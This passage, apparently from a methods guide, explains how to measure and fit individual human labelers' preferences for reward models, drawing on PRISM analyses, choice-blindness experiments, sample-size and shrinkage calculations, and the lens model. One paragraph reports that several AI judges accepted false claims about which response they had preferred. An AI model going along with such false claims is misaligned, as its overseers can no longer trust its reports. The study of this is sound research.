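In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, released in October 2026, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu analyzed these first-turn ratings. Their sample contained 1,396 participants, 29,347 responses and 21 models. They compared each response only with others that the same person had rated for the same prompt, so generous raters and difficult questions could not distort the result.

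They measured 12 features of each response's text. Seven were stand-ins for attributes on the sliders. For example, caution phrases stood in for safety, and the density of numbers and capitalized words stood in for factuality. The other five, which had no slider, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and language typical of refusals or of disclaimers such as "as an AI".

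Length had the largest association with ratings. With the other features and the identity of the AI model held constant, a response that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, refusal language subtracted 2.14, and caution phrases made almost no difference (0.05). The five features without sliders explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did.

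This doesn't mean that people like long answers for their own sake. The median response was only 57 words long, and about 13% broke off mid-sentence because of a cap on length, so a longer response may simply have been one that answered the question. Participants also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, so length may have been a cue for something they valued. The association was weaker, at 1.84 points, in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model. It also comes from 2023 models, and labelers who compare two long answers from a current model may well weight length differently.

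Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority on the sliders also gave more weight to the text feature that stood in for it. Most people had rated most attributes as important, with averages of 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, so the researchers measured each priority relative to the participant's own average. Averaged over the seven attributes, one standard deviation of extra priority raised the weight by only 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

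Most of the text features were poor measures of what the sliders described, so this result doesn't necessarily show a severe lack of self-insight. Caution phrases had essentially no relation to how safe participants thought a response was, and numbers and capitalized words had none to how factual it seemed. A labeler who values safety a great deal may therefore not favor responses that contain phrases like "please be careful".

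The researchers therefore tried another measure, based on how other participants had perceived each AI model. If those participants found a model's answers especially safe, the model received a high safety score. On this measure, people who prioritized an attribute on the sliders did give higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.85 (standard error 0.23). In the same analysis, the effect for the text features was 0.00.

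This result could arise if some people simply responded more to good models in general. To check, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the models' scores on a different attribute, and the average effect fell to −0.06. The link between a stated priority and the matching attribute seems real, but its strength is hard to judge. The scores describe 21 models, not individual responses, and models that did well on one attribute usually did well on the others (average correlation 0.92). After the researchers removed this general quality, the effect was 0.29. Scores averaged over many people are also less noisy than a count of phrases, which may explain part of their advantage.

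The sliders therefore help somewhat in predicting which models a person will like, but very little in predicting which sentences they will like. A developer who added more caveats because someone set the safety slider to 95 would be misusing the answer.

### Comments about length

Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests about length in participants' comments. They found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter or more concise answers and 24% for longer or more detailed ones. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations to predict later ratings.

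The fitted slope predicts that someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their conversations would have a length weight about 6.2 points lower than someone who never raised the subject, enough to cancel the average length weight of 5.56. This is an extrapolation, because hardly anyone asked that often. Relative slider priorities added no detectable information about how a person weighted length.

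The measurement was crude. An independent coder confirmed about three-quarters of the requests the rules flagged, but the rules missed roughly four requests in five. Participants' requests for shorter answers also had no detectable relation to the length weight in the same conversation. This is hard to explain, because we might expect someone who has just complained about length to have marked down the longest answer.

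The reasons participants gave for particular choices followed a different pattern. When participants said that an attribute had influenced their choice, they usually also rated the chosen response highly on that attribute (a standardized association of 0.55). The link between their reasons and the matching text features was very weak (0.03). Participants gave the reasons and the attribute ratings at the same time, about the same response, so the stronger association may partly reflect a wish to be consistent.

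### Stable differences that six conversations can't pin down

If comments predict someone's length weight across conversations, that weight must be at least partly stable. Chen and colleagues measured this stability with a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes between one person's conversations. On a standardized scale, the average length weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses, other things being equal.

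The length weight also varied from one conversation to the next by about the same amount, 0.17. Some of this variation was systematic, with participants rewarding length more when they had written a longer prompt or when the subject was controversial. Lasting differences between people remained after the researchers accounted for this, so these differences don't just reflect some people's habit of writing long prompts. The researchers also found lasting differences on four other features: refusal language, coherence, informational density, and lists and headings.

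The researchers checked the method on simulated data in which all labelers had the same underlying weights. The largest test statistic for length in 100 simulations was 5.7, compared with 103 in the real data. A second method that relies on fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result for length. The evidence for stable weights is therefore good but depends on the statistical model.

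Detecting that people differ is much easier than measuring how a particular person differs. The researchers randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves, estimated the weights in each half, and correlated the two sets of estimates. The average correlation was only 0.02. This is compatible with the evidence for stability, because simulations with real personal differences of the estimated size produced correlations nearly as low, at 0.04 for length. The correlations are low because a typical participant held six conversations and rated about 21 responses, which is very little data for estimating a dozen weights.

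Reported reasons were far more repeatable, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76 across the two halves. That makes them look more trustworthy than they may be, because a person with a mistaken theory about their own choices can still report it consistently.

Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps predict which responses someone will prefer. They started with a pooled model that ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly, then added different kinds of personal information one at a time.

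| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add slider priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Add slider priorities, applied to others' perceptions of each model | +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add the person's taste for particular AI models | +0.13 |
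| Add requests from the person's comments | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, while a gain of 1.11 points means one more in 90. A developer with this much data per person should therefore improve the pooled model first. Demographics made predictions worse, which is a reason not to use nationality or age in place of a labeler's own choices.

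These averages probably understate what some people would gain. The rules detected no requests from most participants, so the comments couldn't change the predictions much for them. Fitted personal weights also improved predictions of people's ratings, but not of how they ranked responses.

Other studies that Chen and colleagues cite had similar results. In PRISM-X, researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and found that training on a person's own data was only slightly better than training on everyone's. In LiteraryTaste, 60 readers each judged 100 pairs of creative texts, and their stated preferences were of limited use for modeling their choices. So collecting more choices doesn't by itself make general statements of taste more informative.

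### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Developers sometimes ask labelers to explain individual choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how far to trust such explanations. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed participants the response they had selected and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four of these times, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that said they had selected it.

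Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, published in 2005, participants chose between photographs of faces, and 87% of swaps went undetected. In one of Wu's examples, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the answer that explained the name by reference to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

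That example is striking but not typical. Wu sorted all 200 justifications by the response they seemed to describe:

| Content of the justification | Number |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the selected response | 18 |
| Matched the response originally selected | 69 |
| Matched the swapped response | 42 |
| Too vague to match either | 71 |

Among the undetected swaps with a traceable justification, 62% of the justifications matched the participant's real choice. Many participants apparently remembered why they had chosen a response and wrote down that reason without noticing, or without mentioning, that the text on the page was different. The 91% figure also depends on a strict definition of detection, which required participants to say outright that they hadn't selected the response. Someone who only called it a poor answer counted as not noticing. AI models did the initial sorting,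 and people verified it.

The 42 justifications that matched the swapped text still show that people can write a fluent and specific reason for a choice they never made. A written explanation therefore isn't good evidence of the labeler's judgment policy, however sensible it sounds.

The experiment doesn't show that labelers lack stable values. Participants made each choice before the swap, so the recorded preference was the one they had expressed. Wu also never asked anyone to judge the same pair twice, which a test of stability would require. Many of the pairs may also have been hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. A person can fail to notice that two mediocre answers were swapped and still consistently value accuracy over brevity.

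To connect choice blindness to training, Wu flips labels at random and fits reward models to them. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer could easily miss the damage. This is a useful warning about wrong labels in general, but choice blindness affects the explanation a labeler gives after choosing, not the label itself, so it can't tell us how many labels are wrong.

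Replacing the labelers with AI judges doesn't make explanations trustworthy either. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the earlier turn contained only their choice, four of the 15 accepted far more of the false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 52%.

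### When to ask, when to fit and when to do both

A reasonable rule is to ask labelers about features they can see and name, to fit weights to their choices when the goal is to learn which features get better labels, and to do both before treating any one labeler differently from the rest.

Asking labelers directly works well for features such as length, formatting and bluntness, especially when a rough answer is enough or when there are only a few choices to learn from. The question should name the feature and force a trade-off. It is easy for everyone to answer "very" to "How important is conciseness?", whereas "Would you read an extra paragraph to get one more example?" makes the labeler weigh the example against the extra reading. PRISM had no questions of this kind, so this advice is based on comments that participants volunteered and still needs a direct test. Asking soon after a set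 of judgments, while the labeler remembers them, should also help.

Questionnaires can't show what a reward model will learn from a set of labels, because labelers may be responding to features that neither they nor the developer thought to mention. To find those features, the developer has to fit feature weights to the labelers' choices. With only 20 or so ratings per person, the developer should fit weights for the whole group, because individual estimates are too noisy to use. Reliable individual weights require many more choices per labeler, on response pairs selected to separate the effects of different features.

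A developer needs both stated and fitted weights for decisions that depend on what an individual labeler values, such as whether to train a separate reward model for people like Ben or to tell Ana and Ben that their priorities conflict. The developer should collect the stated weights before the labeler sees the fitted ones, because the labeler may otherwise adopt those. In earlier choice-blindness experiments that Wu cites, people who received false feedback about which face they preferred carried the false preference into later choices.

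If the stated and fitted weights conflict, the developer should first check whether the measured feature is what the labeler meant, since caution phrases turned out to have little to do with safety. The developer should then check whether the fitted weights are precise enough to establish a conflict. If they are, the labeler can try to pick out their own fitted policy from among several, as the doctors did. A labeler who also fails that test probably lacks insight into their own choices. Even then, the developer shouldn't automatically favor the fitted weights, because someone who says accuracy matters most but keeps rewarding length may see that habit as a mistake to correct.

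## Choosing the comparisons and fitting a policy for each labeler

PRISM was designed for other purposes, and its participants rated too few responses to measure their individual weights. A developer who wants a reliable judgment policy for each labeler has to plan for it before the labeling starts. The steps for doing this come mostly from judgment analysis, with logistic regression replacing ordinary regression because labelers pick a response instead of scoring it. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied many of the same steps to 21 language models that compared pairs of responses. Its human sample was much smaller, with seven raters and 23 pairs.

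### Keeping identities and sharing pairs

The first step is to store each preference label with a code for the labeler and the order in which the two responses appeared. Without the code, later analysis can't separate Ana's choices from Ben's.

Labelers should also judge a common set of pairs. If Ana labels coding questions and Ben labels medical ones, a difference between their fitted weights may come from the questions. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025), a study of short stories, has this weakness. It fitted a separate model to each of 101 readers and found two groups. One was mainly lay readers, who responded to readability and rich vocabulary, and the other was mainly experts, who responded more to themes and emotional development. But each of the study's five datasets included only one kind of reader, so the experts had read different stories from the lay readers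 and rated them on different scales. This could account for some of the difference between the groups.

Having every labeler judge the same pairs is expensive. If 100 labelers all judge the same 300 pairs, the developer pays for 30,000 labels but can train a reward model on only 300 distinct pairs. A compromise is to have all labelers judge a shared core of pairs, which is used to measure the labelers, and to give each labeler other pairs to judge alone. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had less overlap than that. It collected 100 judgments from each of 21 trained annotators on 700 conversations, so about three people judged each conversation. Weights fitted to different pairs are still comparable if the model includes every cue that matters. If it doesn't, a shared core gives some protection because the omitted cues are the same for every labeler.

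### Choosing the cues

The developer then decides which cues to measure. Measures computed from the text, such as word count or the number of headings, are easy to compute and give the same answer every time, but they may miss what labelers perceive, as caution phrases did for safety in PRISM. Marco and colleagues used 17 text measures and kept only those that correlated below 0.7 with one another. That makes the weights easier to estimate, but the weight on a remaining measure then partly reflects the ones they dropped. If a study drops word count and keeps the number of headings, a large weight on headings may actually reflect length.

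People can rate attributes that are hard to compute, such as whether a response is condescending. The raters should not be the labelers under study. Someone who likes a response tends to rate it highly on everything, so a labeler's own ratings may partly reflect the choice they are supposed to explain. Human ratings are also slow and expensive to collect, because each attribute of each response needs several raters.

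A language model can rate attributes far more cheaply. Cao and colleagues had each of their 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, one attribute at a time and in both orders, which took 182.7 million queries. Two models favored the response in one position so strongly that the researchers left them out of the main analysis of the ratings.

A model may also detect attributes where people don't. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three human annotators marked about 20% of the attributes in users' profiles as relevant, while AI judges marked 40–60%. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* describes a test that replaces one human rater at a time with the model and checks whether agreement in the group stays the same, within a set margin. The model tested passed on film ratings, but the data didn't establish that it was equivalent to a person at judging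 the truth of political statements. A developer could run this test on a sample of pairs for each attribute and keep only those attributes on which the model passes.

Every cue has to differ between the two responses in a pair, because anything they share cancels out. The topic of the question, for example, can't have a weight of its own, though it can change how much a labeler cares about length.

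### Choosing the pairs

Natural pairs are pairs of responses that the trained model produced in ordinary use. They show how labelers judge the responses that matter in practice, but their cues are often correlated, and the correlations differ between datasets. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred response tended to be wordier in the Nectar dataset and less wordy in PPE Best-of-K.

The developer can separate the cues by constructing pairs of responses. For example, the developer might ask a language model to cut a response to half its length while keeping every fact, so that length changes but accuracy stays the same. Judgment analysts have used both real and constructed cases, and Doherty and colleagues describe an example of each. In a 1976 study of hiring, insurance managers judged 200 real case files, each with 66 cues. In a reenactment of a strike at Dow Chemical, researchers combined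 five possible outcomes on each of four issues, which gave 625 contracts, and drew 25 at random for the negotiators to evaluate. Combining outcomes at random makes the issues nearly uncorrelated, but it probably also produced some contracts that neither side would have proposed.

Built pairs pose the same problem. Shortening a response usually changes more than its length, because it tends to remove examples and courtesies first. Labelers may notice something odd and start judging how natural the text sounds. A weight measured on rare combinations of cues may also describe a judgment the labeler rarely makes. For this reason, Brunswik objected to experiments that separate cues that normally occur together.

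A compromise is to generate many natural responses and select the pairs whose cues conflict, such as an accurate long answer against a vaguer short one. The developer can then set aside some ordinary pairs as a check. If the weights fitted to the selected pairs also predict choices on the ordinary ones, the loss of realism did little harm. Cue differences are usually measured in standard deviations, and selecting pairs with large differences in length increases the standard deviation. The developer should therefore calculate it from the natural pairs and use that value throughout.

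### Repeating some pairs

Some pairs should appear twice, far enough apart that labelers don't remember them and with the order of the responses reversed. The repeats measure how often a labeler chooses the same response both times, which limits how well any model can predict that labeler's choices. Doherty and colleagues report a 1978 study of faculty salaries in which 25 of the 175 cases were repeats.

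*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of repetition and what each can detect. Repeating an item in a later session reveals answers that don't reflect a stable preference. Rewording the question reveals preferences that depend on the wording, and randomizing the order of the options reveals people who settle for whichever comes first. Developers rarely need all of these, but they need to choose before collecting the data, because they can't add repeats to a finished dataset.

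It is safer to keep inconsistent labelers in the data and report their consistency next to their weights than to use the repeats to drop them. In one of the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators' ratings differed systematically from everyone else's, so removing them did more than reduce noise.

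### Fitting the choices

For each labeler, the developer fits this model:

P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Each d is the first response's lead on one cue, in standard deviations, and each w is the labeler's weight on that cue. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between the scores written as a weighted sum of cue differences, plus a position term, b. A labeler with b = 0.2 picks the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time. If the order is random, b barely affects the weights. If the interface always showed the longer response first, a preference for longer responses would look the same as a habit of picking the first one.

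Some researchers instead enter every pair twice, once in each order with the label reversed. This keeps position from affecting the weights, but it also makes the effect of position impossible to measure. It also doubles the apparent amount of data, so the usual standard errors are too small. Turning ratings into pairs inflates the data even more, since one reader's ratings of 120 stories yield 7,140 pairs.

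The formula doesn't allow ties. He and colleagues let their annotators choose "neutral", and people who used that option often on one task tended to use it often on another (a correlation of 0.73 among the ten who did both). A labeler who avoids "neutral" has to guess on close pairs, which adds noise to the fit. An ordered version of the model can keep the "neutral" answers by treating them as a category between preferring one response and preferring the other.

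The size of a labeler's weights depends on how consistently they choose as well as on their priorities. A labeler who chooses more erratically gets smaller weights on everything, so two labelers can differ on every weight and still have the same priorities.

### How many pairs each labeler must judge

Suppose Ana and Ben no longer choose with perfect consistency but follow the formula above. Ana's weights are 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity, and Ben's are the reverse, so their accuracy weights differ by 0.6. If two responses are equally long but one is a standard deviation more accurate, Ana picks the more accurate one 69% of the time and Ben picks it 55% of the time. Calculating how many pairs are needed to detect the difference between Ana and Ben takes four steps.

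1. A choice is most informative when it could go either way. If p is the chance that the labeler picks the first response, one pair contributes about p(1 − p) units of information about the weight on a cue with a variance of 1. Take the average of p(1 − p) to be 0.2.
2. After n pairs, the variance of one estimated weight is 1/(0.2n), or 5/n. The variance of the difference between two labelers' weights is twice that, 10/n.
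3. The usual test declares a difference when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Setting 0.6 equal to 1.96 × √(10/n) gives n = 107, or about 110 pairs each. The estimate then falls above the threshold half the time, so the test has 50% power.
4. If accuracy and brevity correlate at 0.8, the variance of each weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.8. The number of pairs grows by the same factor, to about 300.

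With 1.96 in the third step, the test misses a real difference half the time, so it isn't much use. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives 80% power and roughly doubles the numbers.

| Correlation between the cues | Pairs per labeler, 50% power | Pairs per labeler, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 220 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 600 |

The calculation assumes that both labelers judge the same number of pairs, that their choices are independent, and that the researcher has measured the cues without error and left out none that correlate with them. It also treats p(1 − p) as unrelated to the size of the cue difference, although choices are more predictable when that difference is large. Accounting for this raises the first figure from 107 to about 113. The figures are for one comparison chosen in advance. If the developer compares two labelers on 12 cues and corrects for the number of tests, the figure rises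 from 110 to about 230. Comparing one labeler with a large group takes half as many pairs as comparing two labelers, because the group's average weight is already known precisely.

An average p(1 − p) of 0.2 describes a rather inconsistent labeler. Someone who judges a pair twice gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which would average 40%. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and on average they must have agreed with themselves at least that often, so their average p(1 − p) was at most 0.135. More consistent labelers have larger weights, which makes the same priorities easier to tell apart. If Ana and Ben gave the same answer on 80% of repeated pairs, their accuracy weights would be about 3.5 and 0.9, and roughly 40 pairs each would give 50% power. Measuring consistency in a pilot with repeated pairs can therefore save a lot of money.

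Cao and colleagues reached similar numbers with a different method. They held the attribute ratings fixed and learned new attribute weights to match each dataset's preference labels. On the three datasets they tested, accuracy improved little after 128 to 256 labels. They were predicting choices, however, which is easier than measuring a particular weight. The weights they fitted to each AI judge's own choices were very stable, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99 across halves of the data. But each of those fits used tens of thousands of choices, more than any human labeler can supply.

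### Shrinking toward the group, and whom it hides

When a labeler has judged only a few dozen pairs, the fitted weights are mostly noise. A hierarchical model improves them by assuming that labelers' true weights follow a bell curve around the group's mean. It pulls each labeler's estimate toward that mean, and pulls harder when there is less data. In the version that *PEBS* uses,

shrunken weight = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group mean, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

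Here τ² is the variance of true weights across labelers, and V is the sampling variance of this labeler's estimate, which is 5/n under the assumptions above. With plenty of data, V is small and the estimate stays close to its original value.

Shrinkage usually improves predictions. In *PEBS*, the typical error in predicting PRISM ratings on a 100-point scale was 25.5 with one fit for everyone, 23.7 with separate fits, and 23.3 with shrinkage. But that method adjusts how each person uses the rating scale, not the weights on cues, and for almost everyone it can't change which of two responses the person is predicted to prefer. Part of the gain remained when the researcher scrambled the reward scores, because that part came from learning who rates generously.

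The same formula can hide a minority. Suppose 90 labelers have a weight of 0.5 on brevity, and the other 10 have a weight of −0.5 because they prefer longer responses. The group mean is 0.4 and the variance between labelers is 0.09.

| Pairs per labeler | Share of own estimate kept (ω) | Average shrunken weight, majority (true value 0.5) | Average shrunken weight, minority (true value −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
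| 20 | 26% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 44 | 44% | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| 300 | 84% | 0.48 | −0.36 |

With 20 pairs each, the typical member of the minority appears to like brevity, though less than others do. With fewer than 44 pairs, the average minority estimate has the wrong sign. This problem isn't visible in the overall error. At 20 pairs, shrinkage cuts the average squared error across all labelers from 0.25 to 0.07, but raises it from 0.25 to 0.46 for the minority. This happens because the bell curve has a single peak, but these labelers form two clusters.

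Two features of the procedure can make this worse. First, labelers who judge fewer pairs are pulled more strongly toward the group's weights, so a minority looks even more typical if its members also judge fewer pairs. Second, the estimate of τ² comes from noisy data and is sometimes negative. The standard remedy is to set it to zero, which gives every labeler exactly the group's weights. With 20 labelers instead of 100, two of them in the minority, and 20 pairs per labeler, this would happen about one time in five.

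Developers should therefore keep the raw estimates and plot them before applying shrinkage. A labeler's raw weight may be far from the mean because of sampling error or because the labeler belongs to a small group with different preferences. Having that person label another hundred pairs would usually show which. Shrinkage is still the right choice for predicting an average labeler's next label, but shrunken estimates are poor evidence that ten people want what everyone else wants.

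### Testing the weights

A model with a dozen weights can fit a labeler's past choices well by chance, so it has to be tested on choices that weren't used to fit it. Doherty and colleagues report that the researchers in the insurance study set aside 160 of the 360 case files for this purpose. The predicted and actual judgments had correlations between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the manager. For the same purpose, He and colleagues set aside 60 of each annotator's 100 judgments.

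Predicting these choices better than chance proves little, because people agree about a lot. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' requirements, and general models picked the right response 70–75% of the time even with no information about the user.

In a better test, the developer randomly reassigns the fitted policies among the labelers, perhaps 1,000 times, and checks how often the reassigned policies predict held-out choices as well as the correct ones do. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* did this with the priorities that PRISM participants had stated on sliders. In about 17% of the random assignments, the link between priorities and text features was at least as strong as in the real one, so the real link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

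Passing this test doesn't make personal weights useful, however. In the original example, where Ana and Ben are perfectly consistent and the cues are uncorrelated, Ana's own weights predict all of her choices, the pooled weights predict 83%, and Ben's weights predict 66%. Switching from pooled to personal weights therefore gains only 17 points, half of the 34-point gap between Ana's weights and Ben's. The other half exists because Ben's weights predict Ana's choices worse than the pooled weights do.

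*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in a system that sorted news articles into categories using each user's earlier articles. Swapping in a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the correct history added only 2.3 points over a model trained without histories. Much of the loss from the swap occurred because the other user had usually dealt with different topics. The loss was 3.6 points with a similar user's history and 0.9 with an artificial history matched on category and content. For users the system hadn't seen in training, the advantage of the correct history over a similar user's was too small to distinguish from zero. A shared set of pairs avoids the problem of differing topics, which is another reason to pay for one.

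Even a wrong profile can change an evaluator's preferences. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred the response written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator saw the true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this shift. *UXBench Pro* reasonably presents this as evidence that matching the profile to the user matters, but the other 43% of the shift didn't depend on having the right profile.

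*Less Is Personal* (2026) sensibly handles such cases by counting a profile as specific to a user only if it improves on having no profile. Otherwise, a bad profile could qualify by beating worse ones. The equivalent test for labelers is whether their own weights predict their held-out choices better than both reassigned weights and the group's weights.

### Simple rules

Some labelers may follow simple rules instead of weighing every cue, an objection that Dhami and Olsson support with work by Dhami and Harries (2001), among others. For example, a labeler might pick the more accurate response, and choose the shorter one only when the two are about equally accurate. This labeler never trades accuracy against brevity, so a pair of weights is the wrong description of how they chose.

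The usual reply, which goes back to the psychologist Paul Hoffman in 1960, is that a weighted sum can still be useful. Suppose the labeler with the simple rule counts two responses as "about equally accurate" when they are within half a standard deviation, and the two cues are uncorrelated. A weighted sum that counts accuracy about twice as much as brevity then makes the same choice as the labeler on 90% of pairs. In nearly all the remaining pairs, one response has a modest lead on one cue and the other response has a larger lead on the other cue.

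The reply works for prediction and for finding out which cues matter to whom, but less well if the developer wants to tell labelers how they judge. The labeler in the example would be right to object to a chart showing "accuracy 67%, brevity 33%". The weights could also mislead on pairs built to make cues conflict, where misses would be more common than 10%.

More flexible models sometimes predict better. Marco and colleagues tried logistic regression for their readers and then chose random forests, which average many decision trees, because they predicted better. But random forests need more data per labeler, and their usual measure of importance has no sign, so it can't distinguish a reader who loves long sentences from one who hates them. With a few hundred choices per person, it seems reasonable to start with the weighted sum, test a few plausible rules against it on held-out pairs, and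 report the rule where it predicts clearly better.

### Finding groups of labelers

A mixture model assumes that there are a few types of labeler, each with its own weights. The fitting program starts with a guess about the types and estimates the probability that each labeler belongs to each type. It then uses those probabilities to refit each type's weights, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

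This takes far fewer choices per person than fitting individual weights. Suppose that half of the labelers are like Ana and half like Ben, that they choose with the moderate consistency assumed in the sample-size calculation, and that the two sets of weights are already known from earlier data. Twenty choices would place a new labeler in the right group about 80% of the time, and 50 choices about 90%. Fitting a labeler's weights separately from 20 choices would give each weight a standard error of 0.5, nearly as large as the difference between Ana and Ben. A mixture also suits the minority of ten better than a bell curve does, because it can have a second peak.

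The main risk is finding groups that don't exist. A mixture model with two types will divide labelers in two even if their weights vary smoothly, and people near the boundary will end up in one group or the other almost by luck. The developer should choose the number of types by checking predictions on labelers left out of the fit.

Another approach is to model each labeler as a blend of types. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for its personalized chatbot, representing each participant as a weighted combination of components shared by everyone. Even so, the chatbot did only slightly better than one trained on pooled data. Either sharing components didn't make up for how little data each person had provided, or people's preferences didn't differ enough for personalization to help much.

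### Principles written by a language model

All of these methods need a list of cues, and the developer may not think of the right ones. A language model can generate candidates. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a model takes pairs of responses with their preference labels and generates principles that would explain the choices, such as "prefer the response that gives concrete examples". The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them on the data and discards those that perform badly. The remaining principles form a short "constitution", whose score is the share of the original preferences that a language model reproduces when following it.

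A constitution is easier to read than a table of weights, but it leaves out how much each principle counts, which a judgment policy is supposed to supply. A list that includes both "be accurate" and "be brief" would fit Ana and Ben equally well. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters by applying the same lists in two ways, first giving the whole list to a language model and then letting each principle cast a vote. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time, and matched the human preferences in 64.5% and 60.7% of cases, respectively.

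They also developed a successor, ICAI+, which drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, and the simple vote became about as accurate as the language model (64.6% against 65.5%). The wording of the principles remained a problem. When two language models applied the same original principle to the same pair, they favored the same response 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model was asked twice. Clifford and colleagues mention two other successors. Movva and colleagues' method looks for features in a model's numerical representation of the text, and Kingslin and colleagues' method refines principles through a debate between simulated personas.

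These methods describe whole datasets. Using a language model to describe one labeler is harder, judging by an example in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026). Llama 3.2, a small model, generated a description of one annotator from 50 of their ratings of whether two questions meant the same thing. According to the description, the annotator gave high scores to paraphrases and low scores to other pairs. This restates the task and would be true of any competent annotator.

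Another approach skips the description and shows a language model some of the labeler's past judgments. In a study by He and colleagues, models received up to eight examples from one annotator and predicted that person's other choices. The best combination beat a model with no examples by 9.9 percentage points, and most of the improvement came from recordings of annotators explaining their choices afterwards. This approach may be useful for prediction, but it produces no weights to compare or show anyone.

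Written principles are probably most useful as a source of cues. Each principle already provides a vote on every pair, for the first response, the second or neither, which a developer can code as 1, −1 or 0. Clifford and colleagues trained decision trees on such votes for whole datasets. A developer could also put the votes into the logistic model for each labeler, using that labeler's own choices to estimate how much each cue suggested by the language model matters.

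## Telling value disagreement from inconsistency, belief and perception

Two labelers who often choose different responses may hold different values. Or they may share values but apply them inconsistently, see different things in the same response, believe different facts, or read the guidelines differently. Any of these can produce the same agreement rate, and some produce the same fitted weights. An equation from judgment analysis separates inconsistency from differences in policy, but separating the other explanations takes further experiments.

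### The lens model equation for two judges

The lens model equation originally compared one judge with a criterion. Dhami and Olsson give the version for two judges, which follows Tucker's 1964 formulation. This version is easiest to derive for judges who score each case on a scale.

1. Split each person's judgment into the part that their fitted policy predicts and a residual: J₁ = P₁ + E₁ and J₂ = P₂ + E₂.
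2. Rescale the judgments so that each person's have a variance of 1. Their correlation, r, is then equal to their covariance, which has four parts: cov(P₁, P₂) + cov(P₁, E₂) + cov(E₁, P₂) + cov(E₁, E₂).
3. Regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue in the model. Both policies are weighted sums of the same cues, so the two middle parts are zero.
4. A person's consistency, R, is the correlation between their judgments and their policy's predictions. After the rescaling, R is also the standard deviation of those predictions, and the residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − R²). Since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, the result is

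r = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

G, or policy similarity, is the correlation between the two policies' predictions. It falls when people weight the cues differently. If the fitted policies allow for nonlinear effects, G also falls when people use the same cue in different ways. For example, Ana may always prefer more detail, while Ben prefers it only up to a point.

R₁ and R₂ limit how closely two people's judgments can agree. Two people with identical policies and an R of 0.8 each can reach a correlation of at most 0.64 through those policies. For the insurance managers described earlier, whose R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, identical policies would have produced correlations of 0.20 to 0.49. Doherty and colleagues report that the managers' averaged judgments had an R of 0.74, higher than any one manager's, as expected if individual errors partly cancel out.

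C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, and the term containing it measures the part of agreement that the model leaves out. If Ana and Ben both notice a false date that none of the measured cues captures, both mark the response down and C rises. Researchers often assume that this term is zero. When both people have an R of 0.7, a C of 0.2 adds 0.10 to the correlation between their ratings. Dhami and Olsson warn that C is hard to interpret, because a low value may mean that nothing systematic is left to explain or that the two people differ in ways the model missed.

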